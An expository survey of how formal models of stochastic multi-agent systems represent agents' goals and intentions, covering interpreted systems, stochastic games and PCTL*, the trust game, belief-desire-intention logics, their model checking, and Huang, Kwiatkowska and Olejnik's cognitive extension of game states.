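# Goals and intentions as state in stochastic multi-agent systems

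## Background: global states, strategies and probability

A multi-agent system is a set of agents, which may be people, robots or computer processes, acting in a shared environment. The system is stochastic if what happens in it depends partly on chance, for instance because a component sometimes fails. Computer scientists build mathematical models of such systems to calculate how likely an outcome is. Most of these models describe the physical situation and the actions open to each agent. A few also record, as part of the system's state, what each agent wants and currently intends to do. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) developed this kind of model furthest, in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, to reason about trust between humans and robots.

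The central question is how to represent a statement such as "Bob intends to share" in a mathematical model, and what one can then compute. Huang and colleagues start from two existing theories, neither of which includes intentions. They take their notion of a state from the logic of knowledge and their treatment of probability from a branch of formal verification, the field that checks system designs mathematically.

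### Local and global states

*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) summarises the interpreted systems framework. At each moment, every agent is in a local state, which encodes the information available to that agent. A separate environment state holds everything else that is relevant. For a system with n agents, the global state is the tuple (s_e, s_1, …, s_n), where s_e is the environment's state and s_i is agent i's local state. A run is a function from times to global states, which describes one complete course that events could take, and a system is a set of runs. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (2025) uses the same tuple.

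When the global state is split into local states, an agent cannot distinguish two situations if its local state is the same in both. The agent knows a fact if that fact holds in every situation it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Fagin and colleagues discuss two generals who can win only by attacking together and who communicate through messengers whom the enemy may capture. After General A sends a messenger, A's local state is the same whether or not the message arrived. The global states differ because General B's local state differs, so A does not know whether B received the message.

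The modeller decides what goes into a local state, which can include more than positions, messages or sums of money. Huang and colleagues later put goals and intentions there.

A model must also specify how one global state leads to the next. In *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, which follows the textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, each agent performs an action and so does the environment. These actions form a joint action, and a transition function gives the resulting global state. The model so far has no probabilities. If the weather might ruin a plan, the model includes one environment action for good weather and another for bad, but not how likely each is. Calculating the chance of an outcome requires a probability distribution over what happens next.

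### Who or what settles the open choices

The simplest probabilistic model is the Markov chain. It has a set of states and, for each state, a fixed probability distribution over the next state. No agent makes choices, and the next state depends only on the current state.

A Markov decision process adds a decision-maker to a Markov chain. In each state, the decision-maker picks from one or more available actions, and a distribution attached to that state and action then determines the next state. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes a Markov chain as a Markov decision process with one choice per state. The paper's example is *First Orchard*, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven reaches the orchard. Each round begins with a throw of a six-sided die. Four faces each name a kind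 of fruit and one moves the raven, so the player has nothing to decide on those five. The sixth face shows a basket, which lets the player pick any fruit still on a tree. The game would be a Markov chain without this choice, and the chance of beating the raven depends on how the player makes it.

Huang and colleagues define a stochastic multiplayer game as a finite set of agents, a finite set of states with some marked as initial, a finite set of actions for each agent, a transition function T, and a labelling that lists the basic facts true in each state. They assume that every state is a global state in the sense above. In a state s, all agents choose their actions simultaneously. These choices form the joint action a, and T(s, a) is the probability distribution over the next state. The joint action contains only the agents' actions, and the distribution now represents the environment's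 contribution. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one agent, and the others perform a silent action, written ⊥, while that agent moves.

| Model | Who picks an action | What chance determines |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | nobody | the next state, given the present one |
| Markov decision process | a single decision-maker | the next state, given the state and the action |
| Turn-based stochastic game | the agent to whom the state belongs | the next state, given the state and the action |
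| Concurrent stochastic game | all agents at once | the next state, given the state and the joint action |

An action strategy maps each history, the finite sequence of states so far, to a probability distribution over the actions available to the agent. The strategy is pure if it always assigns probability 1 to a single action, and mixed (or randomised) otherwise. It is memoryless if it depends only on the last state in the history, and history-dependent if earlier states can also matter. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, also distinguish finite-memory strategies, which depend on the current state and one of finitely many modes. For example, a player needs two modes to cooperate until the first betrayal and defect from then on.

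How elaborate a strategy has to be depends on the model and the aim. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that a memoryless pure strategy is enough for a single decision-maker who wants to maximise the probability of reaching a target. More complicated temporal aims can require memory, but not randomising. In concurrent games, agents may also have to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always plays rock loses to any opponent who knows this.

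A strategy profile assigns a strategy to each agent, leaving no choices open. Huang and Luo (2013) base their logic on this fact in *A logic of Probabilistic Knowledge and Strategy*. Each profile of memoryless strategies turns their game into a Markov chain that keeps only the transitions the profile selects. If only some agents' strategies are fixed, the result is a family of Markov chains, one for each way the other agents might play.

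When every agent has a history-dependent strategy, the system's behaviour is still fully probabilistic, but the next step may depend on more than the present global state. One can restore the Markov property by treating whole histories as the states of the chain. Whether a process counts as a Markov chain therefore depends on how much the modeller includes in a state.

### The trust game

Huang and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a one-shot trust game. Alice starts with 10 dollars and Bob with 5. Alice can withhold her money, in which case both keep what they have, or invest it with Bob. If she invests, Bob turns the combined 15 dollars into 40. He then either shares the money equally, so that each of them has 20, or keeps all 40 dollars, leaving Alice with nothing.

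| | Bob shares | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invests | 20, 20 | 0, 40 |
| Alice withholds | 10, 5 | 10, 5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In this game, it is a Nash equilibrium for Alice to withhold and Bob to keep. If Alice invested while Bob's strategy was to keep, she would lose her 10 dollars. Bob can't gain by changing his strategy either, because he gets 5 whatever it is when Alice withholds. Both would be better off if she invested and he shared, but Bob would then gain by switching to keep, which would leave him with 40 instead of 20.

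People do not reliably play this way. Huang and colleagues remark that experiments have not confirmed the equilibrium under the usual assumption of pure self-interest. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017) reports the same gap for a longer version of the game. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much as she likes. If players care only about money, the investor sends nothing in equilibrium, because the trustee could keep everything in the last round without punishment. Real players typically invest and return substantial sums. This is weaker evidence about the one-shot game than it looks, because a trustee in round three, unlike Bob, still has a relationship to protect. It still suggests that something besides the monetary payoffs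 affects how people behave.

To turn the one-shot game into a stochastic multiplayer game, Huang and colleagues use five states, each recording the last action of Alice and the last action of Bob:

- s0, written (⊥, ⊥), is the start, where Alice is to move.
- s1 follows if Alice withholds, and the game is over.
- s2, written (invest, ⊥), follows if Alice invests, and Bob is to move.
- s3 follows if Bob keeps the money.
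- s4, written (⊥, share), follows if Bob shares it.

The states have labels instead of dollar amounts. For example, s1 has the label "Alice is richer than Bob", and s3 has the label "Bob is richer than Alice".

In the game used to illustrate stochastic systems, every joint action leads to exactly one next state, so all the uncertainty comes from the strategies. Huang and colleagues give Alice two mixed strategies. Under the passive strategy, she withholds with probability 0.7 and invests with probability 0.3. Under the active one, she withholds with probability 0.1 and invests with probability 0.9. Bob has two pure strategies, always sharing or always keeping. Each of the four strategy profiles produces a Markov chain over the same five states. Multiplying out the probabilities and payoffs gives the following results.

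| Alice's and Bob's strategies | Ends in s1 (withheld) | Ends in s3 (kept) | Ends in s4 (shared) | Expected dollars (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passive, share | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 13, 9.5 |
| passive, keep | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 7, 15.5 |
| active, share | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 19, 18.5 |
| active, keep | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1, 36.5 |

If Alice is active, she can expect 19 dollars or 1 dollar, depending on Bob's strategy. Her best choice also depends on his strategy, since she does better being passive if he keeps.

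### Probabilities before and after the strategies are fixed

The game as described does not determine the probability that Bob shares, because that probability depends on the agents' strategies. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. To find the probability of a step from s to s′, we multiply the probability that the strategies give to each joint action a after the history so far by T(s, a)(s′), then sum over all a. For the path from s0 through s2 to s4, the product is p × q, where p is the probability that Alice invests and q is the probability that Bob then shares. This can be any number from 0 to 1, depending on the strategies. For the active Alice and the sharing Bob, it is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

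Once a profile is fixed, a standard construction extends these probabilities from finite paths to sets of infinite paths. It assigns the probability of each finite path to the set of all its infinite continuations. This gives a definite probability to an open-ended event such as "Bob eventually shares".

Even without knowing the players' strategies, one can compute a range for the probability of an event. The minimum is the lowest probability (strictly, the infimum) over all strategy profiles, and the maximum is the highest (the supremum). For the event that Bob shares, the range is 0 to 1, which doesn't help Alice. The range is more informative in *First Orchard*, because the die limits how much even the best or worst player can affect the outcome.

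Researchers state such questions in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) dates the earliest work to the 1980s, when the main aim was to prove randomised algorithms correct. Later work introduced the logic PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), first for Markov chains and then for Markov decision processes. More recently, researchers have developed temporal logics and algorithms for stochastic games. Model checking means computing whether a given model satisfies a given formula.

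Huang and colleagues use PCTL*, a more expressive relative of PCTL that allows temporal operators to nest freely. Path formulas describe a whole course of events, with operators for "in the next state" and "until", from which "eventually" and "always" can be defined. State formulas describe the situation reached so far. Besides the basic labels, they include "on every path, ψ" and "the probability of ψ is at least q" (or at most q, or strictly above or below it), where ψ is a path formula. Probabilities depend on the agents' strategies, so the definition considers every strategy. "At least q" is true if the minimum probability across strategies is at least q, and "at most q" is true if the maximum is at most q. If either bound is true, it therefore holds however the agents behave.

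Here are three formulas about the trust game in words, each evaluated at the start:

1. The probability that Alice invests in the next step is at most 0.9.
2. The probability that Bob eventually keeps the money is at most 1.
3. There is a path that eventually reaches a state in which Alice is richer than Bob.

Huang and colleagues describe all three as true. The second is trivially true, as they point out, and s1 makes the third true. The first does not follow from their definition, because the maximum ranges over all of Alice's strategies, including investing for certain, which gives a probability of 1. The formula is true only if Alice has to use the active strategy, the passive one or some mixture of the two, in which case the maximum is 0.9. This is a small slip in an illustration and easy to repair, but it shows that a bound on what Alice will do needs a restriction on her strategies,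 and the physical description of the game does not include one.

The minimum and maximum also treat the agents as one group. The maximum probability that Alice ends up with 20 dollars is 1, but this requires her to invest and Bob to be generous. Logics for games can express what Alice can secure by herself with a coalition operator, which means that a group of agents has strategies that ensure some bound whatever the remaining agents do. Kwiatkowska and colleagues include this operator in their 2021 survey. It can express that Alice alone cannot secure any positive probability of getting 20 dollars, because Bob may keep everything. Huang and colleagues leave the operator out, so the PCTL* formulas above cannot distinguish what Alice can achieve alone from what she and Bob could achieve together.

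These formulas also cannot express that Bob intends to share. Their basic propositions are labels on states, and s2, where Alice has invested and Bob has not yet moved, is a single state with the same labels whether Bob is about to share or keep. The closest thing to his intention is the strategy someone picks for him before doing the calculation, which is not part of any state. For "Bob intends to share" to be true or false at that point in the game, s2 would have to be split into at least two physically identical states that differ in what they record about Bob.

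## Goals and intentions in belief-desire-intention logics

To record Bob's intention in a model, the modeller needs an account of what an intention is. Most computer scientists who have needed one took it from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who set it out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Bratman argued that intentions have their own role in practical reasoning, and he treated them as partial plans that an agent is committed to carrying out. Most philosophical theories instead reduced intentions to beliefs and desires, as Rao and Georgeff (1991) recount in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*.

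Suppose a patient intends to have a tooth filled on Tuesday. She then has to work out the means, such as finding a dentist, booking an appointment and getting there. Her intention also rules out incompatible options, such as a day trip on Tuesday, before she has considered how much she would enjoy them. The intention persists, so she doesn't reconsider it every morning, although she may if she learns something new, for instance that the tooth is healthy. This helps an agent with limited time to deliberate, because it doesn't have to keep revisiting its decisions and can build other plans on them.

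Desires don't work this way. The patient may want the filling and also want never to see a dentist again, and she can live with the conflict until she has to act. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, give the usual rule: an agent's intentions must be consistent with one another, while its desires need not be. For *BDI Logics* (2015), a handbook chapter, the mark of an intention is that the agent is committed to it. Goals lie somewhere in between. In Rao and Georgeff's usage, they are desires that the agent has chosen, that are consistent, and that the agent believes to be achievable. (Huang and colleagues later use the word more loosely and let an agent hold inconsistent goals.)

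An intention also differs from a prediction. The patient expects the drilling to hurt, but she doesn't intend it to. She won't look for ways to make it hurt, or feel that something has gone wrong if it doesn't. As Rao and Georgeff point out, she can still use the prediction in her planning, by bringing a strong painkiller. If she intended the pain, that intention would rule out taking the painkiller.

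A BDI logic expresses these distinctions with operators for belief, desire (or goal) and intention. Its semantics usually relies on possible worlds, which are alternative ways things could be. An accessibility relation links the agent's present situation to the worlds compatible with its beliefs, and the agent believes a statement if it is true in all of those worlds.

### Intention as a persistent goal

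Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, formalised parts of Bratman's theory by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Their possible worlds are time lines, each a complete sequence of events. The agent chooses a subset of the time lines compatible with its beliefs, and whatever is true in all the chosen time lines is a goal.

Intentions do not get a relation of their own. Cohen and Levesque define them through the notion of a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that φ if it meets these conditions:

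1. It believes that φ is not true now.
2. It has the goal that φ be true at some later time.
3. It will not drop this goal before it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

The first clause limits persistent goals to things the agent still has to achieve. The third expresses the commitment by listing the only acceptable reasons for giving up the goal. An agent intends to do an action if it has the persistent goal of having done it just after believing it was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents. For example, someone who intends to ring a doorbell but rings it by stumbling against it has not carried out her intention.

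Cohen and Levesque call this kind of commitment fanatical. They also define a relativised version, which adds a condition under which the agent may drop the commitment. For example, the patient's intention might depend on the dentist's diagnosis, so she could drop it if an X-ray showed no decay.

The definition's third clause is about the future, so whether the patient has a persistent goal on Sunday depends partly on what she does on Monday. If she drops the goal on Monday out of boredom, she did not have a persistent goal on Sunday, and so she never had the intention. The definition therefore has the odd consequence that no one can drop an intention on a whim. Rao and Georgeff avoid this by treating intention as a basic attitude and putting the rules for keeping or dropping it into separate axioms.

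### Worlds that branch

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, each possible world is a time tree with a single past and a branching future. A world at a particular time is called a situation. Each step along a branch is labeled with an event and whether it succeeded or failed. In their example, a successful bank robbery has different consequences from a failed one, and both differ from the thief never trying. A statement about the future is *optional* if it is true on at least one path from the present point, and *inevitable* if it is true on every path.

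Three accessibility relations link a situation to the agent's belief worlds, goal worlds and intention worlds. BEL(φ) is true if φ is true in all the belief worlds at that time, and GOAL(φ) and INTEND(φ) work the same way.

The model separates what the agent doesn't know from what it hasn't decided. If a patient doesn't know whether the surgery is open, she has several belief worlds, and if she also hasn't decided whether to go, each of those worlds has several branches. Rao and Georgeff compare this with a decision tree, in which the arcs from a chance node correspond to different worlds and the arcs from a decision node to branches within one world. In a companion paper, *Deliberation and Its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (1991), they add probabilities and payoffs and show how to transform a decision tree into possible worlds. The basic logic has no probabilities or payoffs, and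 an event in it has at most one successful and one failed outcome at any point.

To connect the relations, Rao and Georgeff define a sub-world as a world that one can get from another by pruning branches and leaving everything else unchanged. They then impose two conditions:

- Every belief world has a sub-world among the goal worlds.
- Every goal world has a sub-world among the intention worlds.

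A goal world contains only the futures from its belief world that the agent wants, and an intention world contains only the futures from that goal world that the agent has committed to. The first condition, called strong realism, means that an agent with the goal that φ be possible must also believe that φ is possible, but need not believe that φ will happen.

This logic can express the statement about Bob that could not be expressed before. After Alice invests, Bob believes that he can share or keep the money, so his belief world has a branch for each. If he intends to share, his intention world is the same tree without the "keep" branch. The formula INTEND(does(share)) is then true, where does(e) means that event e comes next on every path, whether or not it succeeds. If he intends to keep the money, his intention world lacks the "share" branch instead, even though the physical situation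 is the same.

A further axiom links intentions to behaviour: INTEND(does(e)) implies does(e), for any action e that the agent can perform directly in one step. Taken literally, this means that Bob tries to share next on every path in the actual world, even though he still believes he could keep the money. The environment determines only whether the attempt succeeds. The axiom does not restrict an agent that hasn't yet settled on a single action.

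### Side effects

The dentist example is a standard test for these logics. A patient intends to have her tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt. A good logic should not imply that she intends the pain.

Cohen and Levesque's logic has difficulty here because the chosen time lines are a subset of those compatible with the agent's beliefs, so anything the agent believes is also a goal. The patient has the goal that the sun will rise, and since every time line with a filling also includes pain, she has the pain as a goal too. Cohen and Levesque can reply that the pain is not a *persistent* goal, because she might later stop believing that fillings hurt and then drop the goal. Rao and Georgeff object that this doesn't help a patient who never stops believing it. The reply also makes her present intention depend on whether she will change her belief about fillings, which seems irrelevant.

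Rao and Georgeff's own solution requires every belief world to have a matching goal world, but allows additional goal worlds that match no belief world. Suppose that in the patient's belief world every path with a filling includes pain. Pruning branches cannot change this, so the same is true in the matching goal world. But if there is a second goal world with a painless filling, then pain is not true in all her goal worlds, so it is not a goal. The same reasoning applies to intentions, and it works no matter how firmly or how long she believes that fillings hurt.

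This solves the formal problem, since a patient can now consistently intend the filling, always believe that it will hurt, and not intend the pain. It is less successful as an explanation, because the logic permits this combination but does not require it. The same axioms also hold in a model without the additional goal world, where the patient does intend the pain.

The painless world is also hard to interpret. It makes some sense as a goal world, because she would like a painless filling. But the conditions require it to have a sub-world among her intention worlds, which Rao and Georgeff describe as worlds the agent has committed to trying to realise. She believes a painless filling is impossible and is not trying to get one.

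Finally, the solution covers only side effects that follow from the agent's beliefs. Goals and intentions are still closed under logical implication, so an agent intends every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it intends. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this defect, which affects most logics of this type. They mention a weaker semantics that would partly remove it but don't adopt it.

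### When an agent may give up

Rao and Georgeff use axioms about change over time to state their rules for keeping intentions. They define three strategies for an agent that intends φ to eventually come true.

| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes that φ is true |
| Single-minded | it believes that φ is true, or no longer believes that φ is possible |
| Open-minded | it believes that φ is true, or no longer has φ as a goal |

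If every dentist in the country retired, a blindly committed patient would still intend to have her tooth filled, while a single-minded one would drop the intention. An open-minded patient could also drop it because she no longer wanted the tooth filled. Agents can mix these strategies, for instance by being open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Rao and Georgeff identify Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent with a single-minded agent whose beliefs are always true.

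Another axiom rules out endless procrastination by requiring an agent to drop every intention eventually. Under blind commitment, the agent may drop an intention only once it believes it has succeeded, so the two axioms together imply that it will inevitably come to believe this. The patient without dentists would come to believe, falsely, that someone had filled her tooth. If we also assume that the agent's beliefs are always true, its success is inevitable, whatever its environment is like.

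The axioms guarantee success by excluding every model in which the agent fails, so this result doesn't show that determined agents succeed. Rao and Georgeff point out that the proofs never use the axiom linking intention to action, which means the result holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They therefore prove another theorem with stronger assumptions. A single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it performs an intended action at every step and still believes after each one that success is possible. If its beliefs are also true, it will succeed.

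### The Little Nell problem

The AI researcher Drew McDermott posed a problem in 1982 about an agent that is too sure of itself. Nell is tied to a railway track, and Dudley plans to free her before the train arrives. He is confident that the plan will work, so he concludes that Nell will be safe. He then reasons that she doesn't need rescuing, and drops the plan.

Cohen and Levesque's definition blocks the last step. Dudley may drop a persistent goal only if he believes that it is already true or that it never will be, and believing that Nell *will* be safe meets neither condition. He cannot lose the goal while he holds that belief, because in their logic everything an agent believes is also a goal. This is also why the patient had the goal of being in pain.

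Relativised intentions are less secure. If Dudley's intention to rescue Nell depends on the condition that she is going to die, he stops believing the condition once he is confident that he will save her, and he may then abandon the rescue. The condition has to be that Nell would die if he did nothing, but the definition of a relativised intention doesn't require him to choose that one.

Rao and Georgeff rely on the difference between optional and inevitable. If Dudley intends that Nell will inevitably be free, the axioms imply that he believes she is free on some path, but not that he believes she is free on every path. He also believes the theorem about single-minded agents, because agents in this logic believe everything that is provable. He can therefore reason that he will succeed if he keeps acting as he intends, and that he may fail otherwise. His confidence depends on his continuing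 to act, so it gives him no reason to stop.

This is a good answer for a single-minded Dudley but less convincing for an open-minded one, who may drop the plan as soon as Nell's freedom is no longer his goal. Rao and Georgeff handle this case by assuming that his goals survive his actions. They therefore assume an answer to the question McDermott's story raises, which is whether a goal survives the belief that it is already taken care of.

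### How often to reconsider

The commitment axioms specify the grounds for dropping an intention, but not how often an agent should check whether those grounds exist. Checking takes time that the agent could spend acting. An agent that never checks may keep pursuing a goal that has become impossible, or miss a better one.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff investigated this trade-off in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles, where holes appear and disappear. The agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long planning took, and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before it planned again. A cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity, while a bold agent carried out its whole plan before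 reconsidering. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score as a fraction of the points available.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed fast, cautious agents tended to do better, since they noticed sooner that a hole had gone or that a better one had appeared. Bold agents also had an advantage when planning took longer. They did better still when Kinny and Georgeff had them reconsider in response to particular events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for. Such an agent is roughly single-minded in Rao and Georgeff's sense, because it keeps its plan until it sees that the plan can't succeed.

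Later experiments with a fuller version of Tileworld replicated and extended these results, and the value of sticking to a plan depended considerably on the environment. The experiments support Bratman's claim that stable intentions are useful to an agent with limited time, but they don't identify a best level of commitment. They also concern a lone agent collecting points, whereas in the trust game Bob's commitment to sharing would matter to Alice too, since she has to decide whether to rely on it.

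### From accessibility relations to running systems

The Tileworld agents were programs that stored their intentions in memory as plans. Belief-desire-intention logics instead describe intentions using sets of possible worlds, and it isn't obvious how these sets relate to the stored plans.

Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, calls a theory of agency computationally grounded if we can interpret it in terms of a concrete computational model. Otherwise, he argues, we can't claim that the theory expresses properties of real multi-agent systems. The logic of knowledge is grounded in this sense, because we can inspect the system to see whether an agent's local state is the same in two situations.

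In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the modeller has to stipulate an agent's intention relation. Suppose Bob is a computer program and we know its code and the full contents of its memory. Their definitions still don't provide a way to work out which worlds are Bob's intention worlds.

Agiollo and Omicini note that many programming frameworks use beliefs, desires and intentions as their main data structures, and that pursuing an intention typically means that the agent has selected a plan to execute. In such a program, we can identify the part of memory that contains the intention. But to apply a theorem about single-minded agents to the program, we would still have to construct accessibility relations from that memory and show that they satisfy the axioms.

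Critics also complained that BDI logics lacked complete axioms and that nobody could compute with them efficiently, as Rao and Georgeff (1995) report. Their *Decision procedures for BDI logics* (1998) answered the first complaint by giving sound and complete axioms for a family of these logics. It also gives procedures for testing whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that some model makes it true. Engineers, however, usually want to know whether a formula is true of one particular system, which requires model checking.

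Bourahla (2005) attributes the difficulty of model checking to having to specify the possible worlds and the relation between them. Klaus Schild had offered a way around part of the problem in 2000 by showing that the basic BDI logic translates into the μ-calculus, a standard logic for reasoning about concurrent programs. Each situation (a world at a time) becomes a state, and the three accessibility relations become kinds of transition between states, alongside the passage of time. "Bob believes φ" then means that φ is true after every belief transition. Existing results and algorithms for the μ-calculus therefore apply to BDI logic too.

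The translation no longer treats each world as a single tree. Rao and Georgeff's conditions require one whole tree to result from pruning another, but a μ-calculus formula follows transitions from state to state and cannot express this comparison. Axioms can restore some of its consequences, such as the rule that an agent believes its goals to be possible, but not the condition itself. Huang and colleagues similarly argue that the subtree relation makes BDI logics hard to verify automatically, and they write that the only attempt at model checking such logics ignored the internal structure of the worlds.

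La Torre and Parlato (2020), in *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities*, cite an earlier algorithm by Rao and Georgeff that runs in polynomial time but requires each world to have finitely many time points, which excludes systems meant to run indefinitely. La Torre and Parlato remove this restriction by treating each world as an infinite tree generated from a finite transition system. They also use a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states, to track which worlds are accessible as events occur.

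In one example, a robot can fetch beer from a refrigerator or open the front door, and an automaton tracks its beliefs. The robot does not know whether there is beer or whether someone is at the door, so there are four belief worlds, all accessible at first. When the robot finds no beer, the automaton moves to a state from which only the two worlds without beer are accessible. If the doorbell rings, it moves to a state from which only the worlds with a visitor are accessible. A second automaton does the same for the robot's desires, using two more worlds. The modeller still invents the accessibility relation, but it now depends on something concrete, the current state of an automaton.

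This generality makes model checking PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. La Torre and Parlato's algorithm takes time exponential in the number of worlds because it tracks the current state of every world at once. The robot example has six worlds with three states each, which allows up to 3⁶ = 729 combinations before counting the automata. With twelve worlds, the bound would be 531,441. Many combinations may never occur, and the prototype took less than a second on a handful of small benchmarks. But the method does not yet cover multiple agents, has no probabilities, and omits the sub-world conditions from its definition of a model.

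### Intentions as dated records

In *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009), the computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed a different starting point, a planner that keeps its beliefs in one database and its intentions in another. An intention is a pair (a, t), meaning that the agent will perform action a at time t. For example, a patient's intention might be (visit the dentist, Tuesday at ten). The theory must then define which combinations of database entries are coherent and how the databases should change when the agent learns something or adopts a new plan.

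The coherence rules forbid an agent to intend two incompatible actions at the same time, or to intend an action while believing that its preconditions will be false. But the agent may assume that its intended actions will have their normal effects, and plan on that basis. If the patient learns that the surgery is closed on Tuesday, she has to remove the record, and then the beliefs that depended on it, such as the belief that she will be able to chew properly by Wednesday.

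This directly addresses both of the earlier problems. The pain of the filling belongs in the belief database as an expected effect, and no rule copies it into the intention database. Dudley's belief that Nell will be safe depends on his record of the planned rescue, so if he deleted the record, he would also lose the belief that was supposed to justify deleting it.

Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham formalised the proposal in *Joint Revision of Beliefs and Intention* (2010), which gives rules for revising both databases together. Marc van Zee and colleagues extended this work in *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020). They count beliefs and intentions as coherent if the agent could carry out all its intended actions with their preconditions satisfied. They state postulates for revising the databases repeatedly, modelled on the standard theory of rational belief change. Their representation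 theorem shows that these postulates characterise a class of revision methods based on orderings of the possible models.

Shoham's records are more limited than the intentions in BDI logics. They concern particular actions at particular times, so an aim such as "have healthy teeth" stays outside the intention database until a planner turns it into actions. But a running system can store the records, and an observer with access to it can read them. The databases do not include probabilities, so one can check whether Bob's plan to share the money fits his beliefs, but not calculate how likely he is to still have that plan when his turn comes.

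## Writing goals and intentions into the global state

In the original trust game, the state after Alice invests is the same whether Bob is about to share the money or keep it. Huang and colleagues add each player's goals and current intention to the state, so these two cases become different states. They follow Bratman in treating an intention as a plan the agent is committed to, but they record it in the state, where anyone with access to the model can look it up.

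### What a state records

For each agent A, the modeller lists a set of goals, Goal_A, and a set of intentions, Int_A. Two functions then read A's cognitive state off a global state s:

- gs_A(s) is the set of goals A has in s, which can be any subset of Goal_A.
- is_A(s) is A's intention in s, a single member of Int_A.

Huang and colleagues treat goals as abstract attitudes, such as selflessness or a taste for risk, which rarely change. Intentions are more concrete and change more often, in response to the agent's goals and its beliefs about others. The modeller pairs each intention with one action strategy, which the agent follows while it has that intention. Goals affect behaviour only through the intentions they lead the agent to adopt.

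In the extended trust game, Alice's possible goals are *passive* (keeping her cash) and *active* (investing it). Her intentions have the same names and stand for her two mixed strategies. She invests with probability 0.3 when her intention is *passive* and 0.9 when it is *active*. Bob's possible goals are *investor* (seeking long-term profits) and *opportunist* (seeking a quick gain). His intentions are *share* and *keep*.

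A state now has six entries: Alice's last action, Bob's last action, Alice's goals, Bob's goals, Alice's intention and Bob's intention. For example, suppose an active Alice has just invested with Bob, who is an investor and intends to share. The state is

(invest, ⊥, {active}, {investor}, active, share).

If Bob intends to keep the money, the last entry is "keep" and the other five stay the same. Alice can't tell these two states apart because she doesn't observe Bob's cognitive state, only her own and both players' last actions.

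Another way to represent Bob's motives is to change his payoffs. Huang and colleagues take an example from Benjamin Kuipers, who adds 5 to Bob's payoff if he shares, for gaining Alice's trust, and subtracts 20 if he keeps the money, for losing it. Bob then gets 25 from sharing and 20 from keeping, so Alice investing and Bob sharing is a Nash equilibrium. Huang and colleagues call this the new equilibrium, but the old one remains, because the adjustments don't change Alice's payoffs, or Bob's when she withholds. The adjusted payoffs also fix how much Bob cares about Alice's trust. If goals are part of the state, a single model can include different possibilities for whether he cares about it.

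### Legal and possible changes of mind

The model also needs to specify how goals and intentions change. Huang and colleagues do this by analogy with physical actions:

| | Actions | Goals and intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent could ever choose | Act_A | Goal_A and Int_A |
| What the model allows in a given state | transition function | legal goal function and legal intention function |
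| How likely each choice is after a given history | action strategy | cognitive strategy |

The legal goal function ω^g_A maps a state to the goal sets agent A may adopt there, and the legal intention function ω^i_A maps it to the intentions A may adopt. Together they form A's cognitive mechanism. After a history ρ, A's cognitive strategy gives a probability distribution π^g_A(ρ) over goal sets and another, π^i_A(ρ), over intentions.

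An intention is *legal* if the legal intention function includes it, and *possible* if the cognitive strategy gives it positive probability. Every possible intention must be legal, but an agent may be allowed to adopt an intention that it never adopts. For example, once Alice has invested, Bob's legal intentions are *share* and *keep*, whatever his goals are. His intention strategy is to adopt *share* if he is an investor and believes that Alice is active, and *keep* otherwise. If Bob is an opportunist, *share* is therefore legal but not possible.

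Bob can't observe Alice's goal, so his strategy can't depend on it directly. His only evidence about it is that she invested, which she is more likely to do if she is active. In the one-shot game he chooses only after she has invested, and Huang and colleagues set his strategy so that he then always shares if he is an investor. His belief about Alice therefore doesn't affect what he does in this example, although it could in a repeated game.

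The modeller can't make sharing illegal for an opportunist but legal for an investor. Huang and colleagues require that if any agent can't distinguish two states, the legal changes are the same in both, for every agent. Alice can't distinguish an investor from an opportunist, so Bob must have the same legal intentions whichever he is. The modeller can only express this difference in Bob's cognitive strategy. Legal functions are better suited to public rules, such as a ban on certain plans in certain situations.

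Huang and colleagues' 2017 version of the framework separated these ideas less clearly. It had no legal functions, and an agent's cognitive mechanism instead contained the probabilities that the agent assigned to other agents' changes of mind. Bob could change to a new goal only if Alice gave that change positive probability. If she was certain that he was an opportunist, the model contained no transition by which he could become an investor. The 2019 version separates what Bob may adopt, what he would adopt and what Alice expects him to adopt, so her expectations can be wrong.

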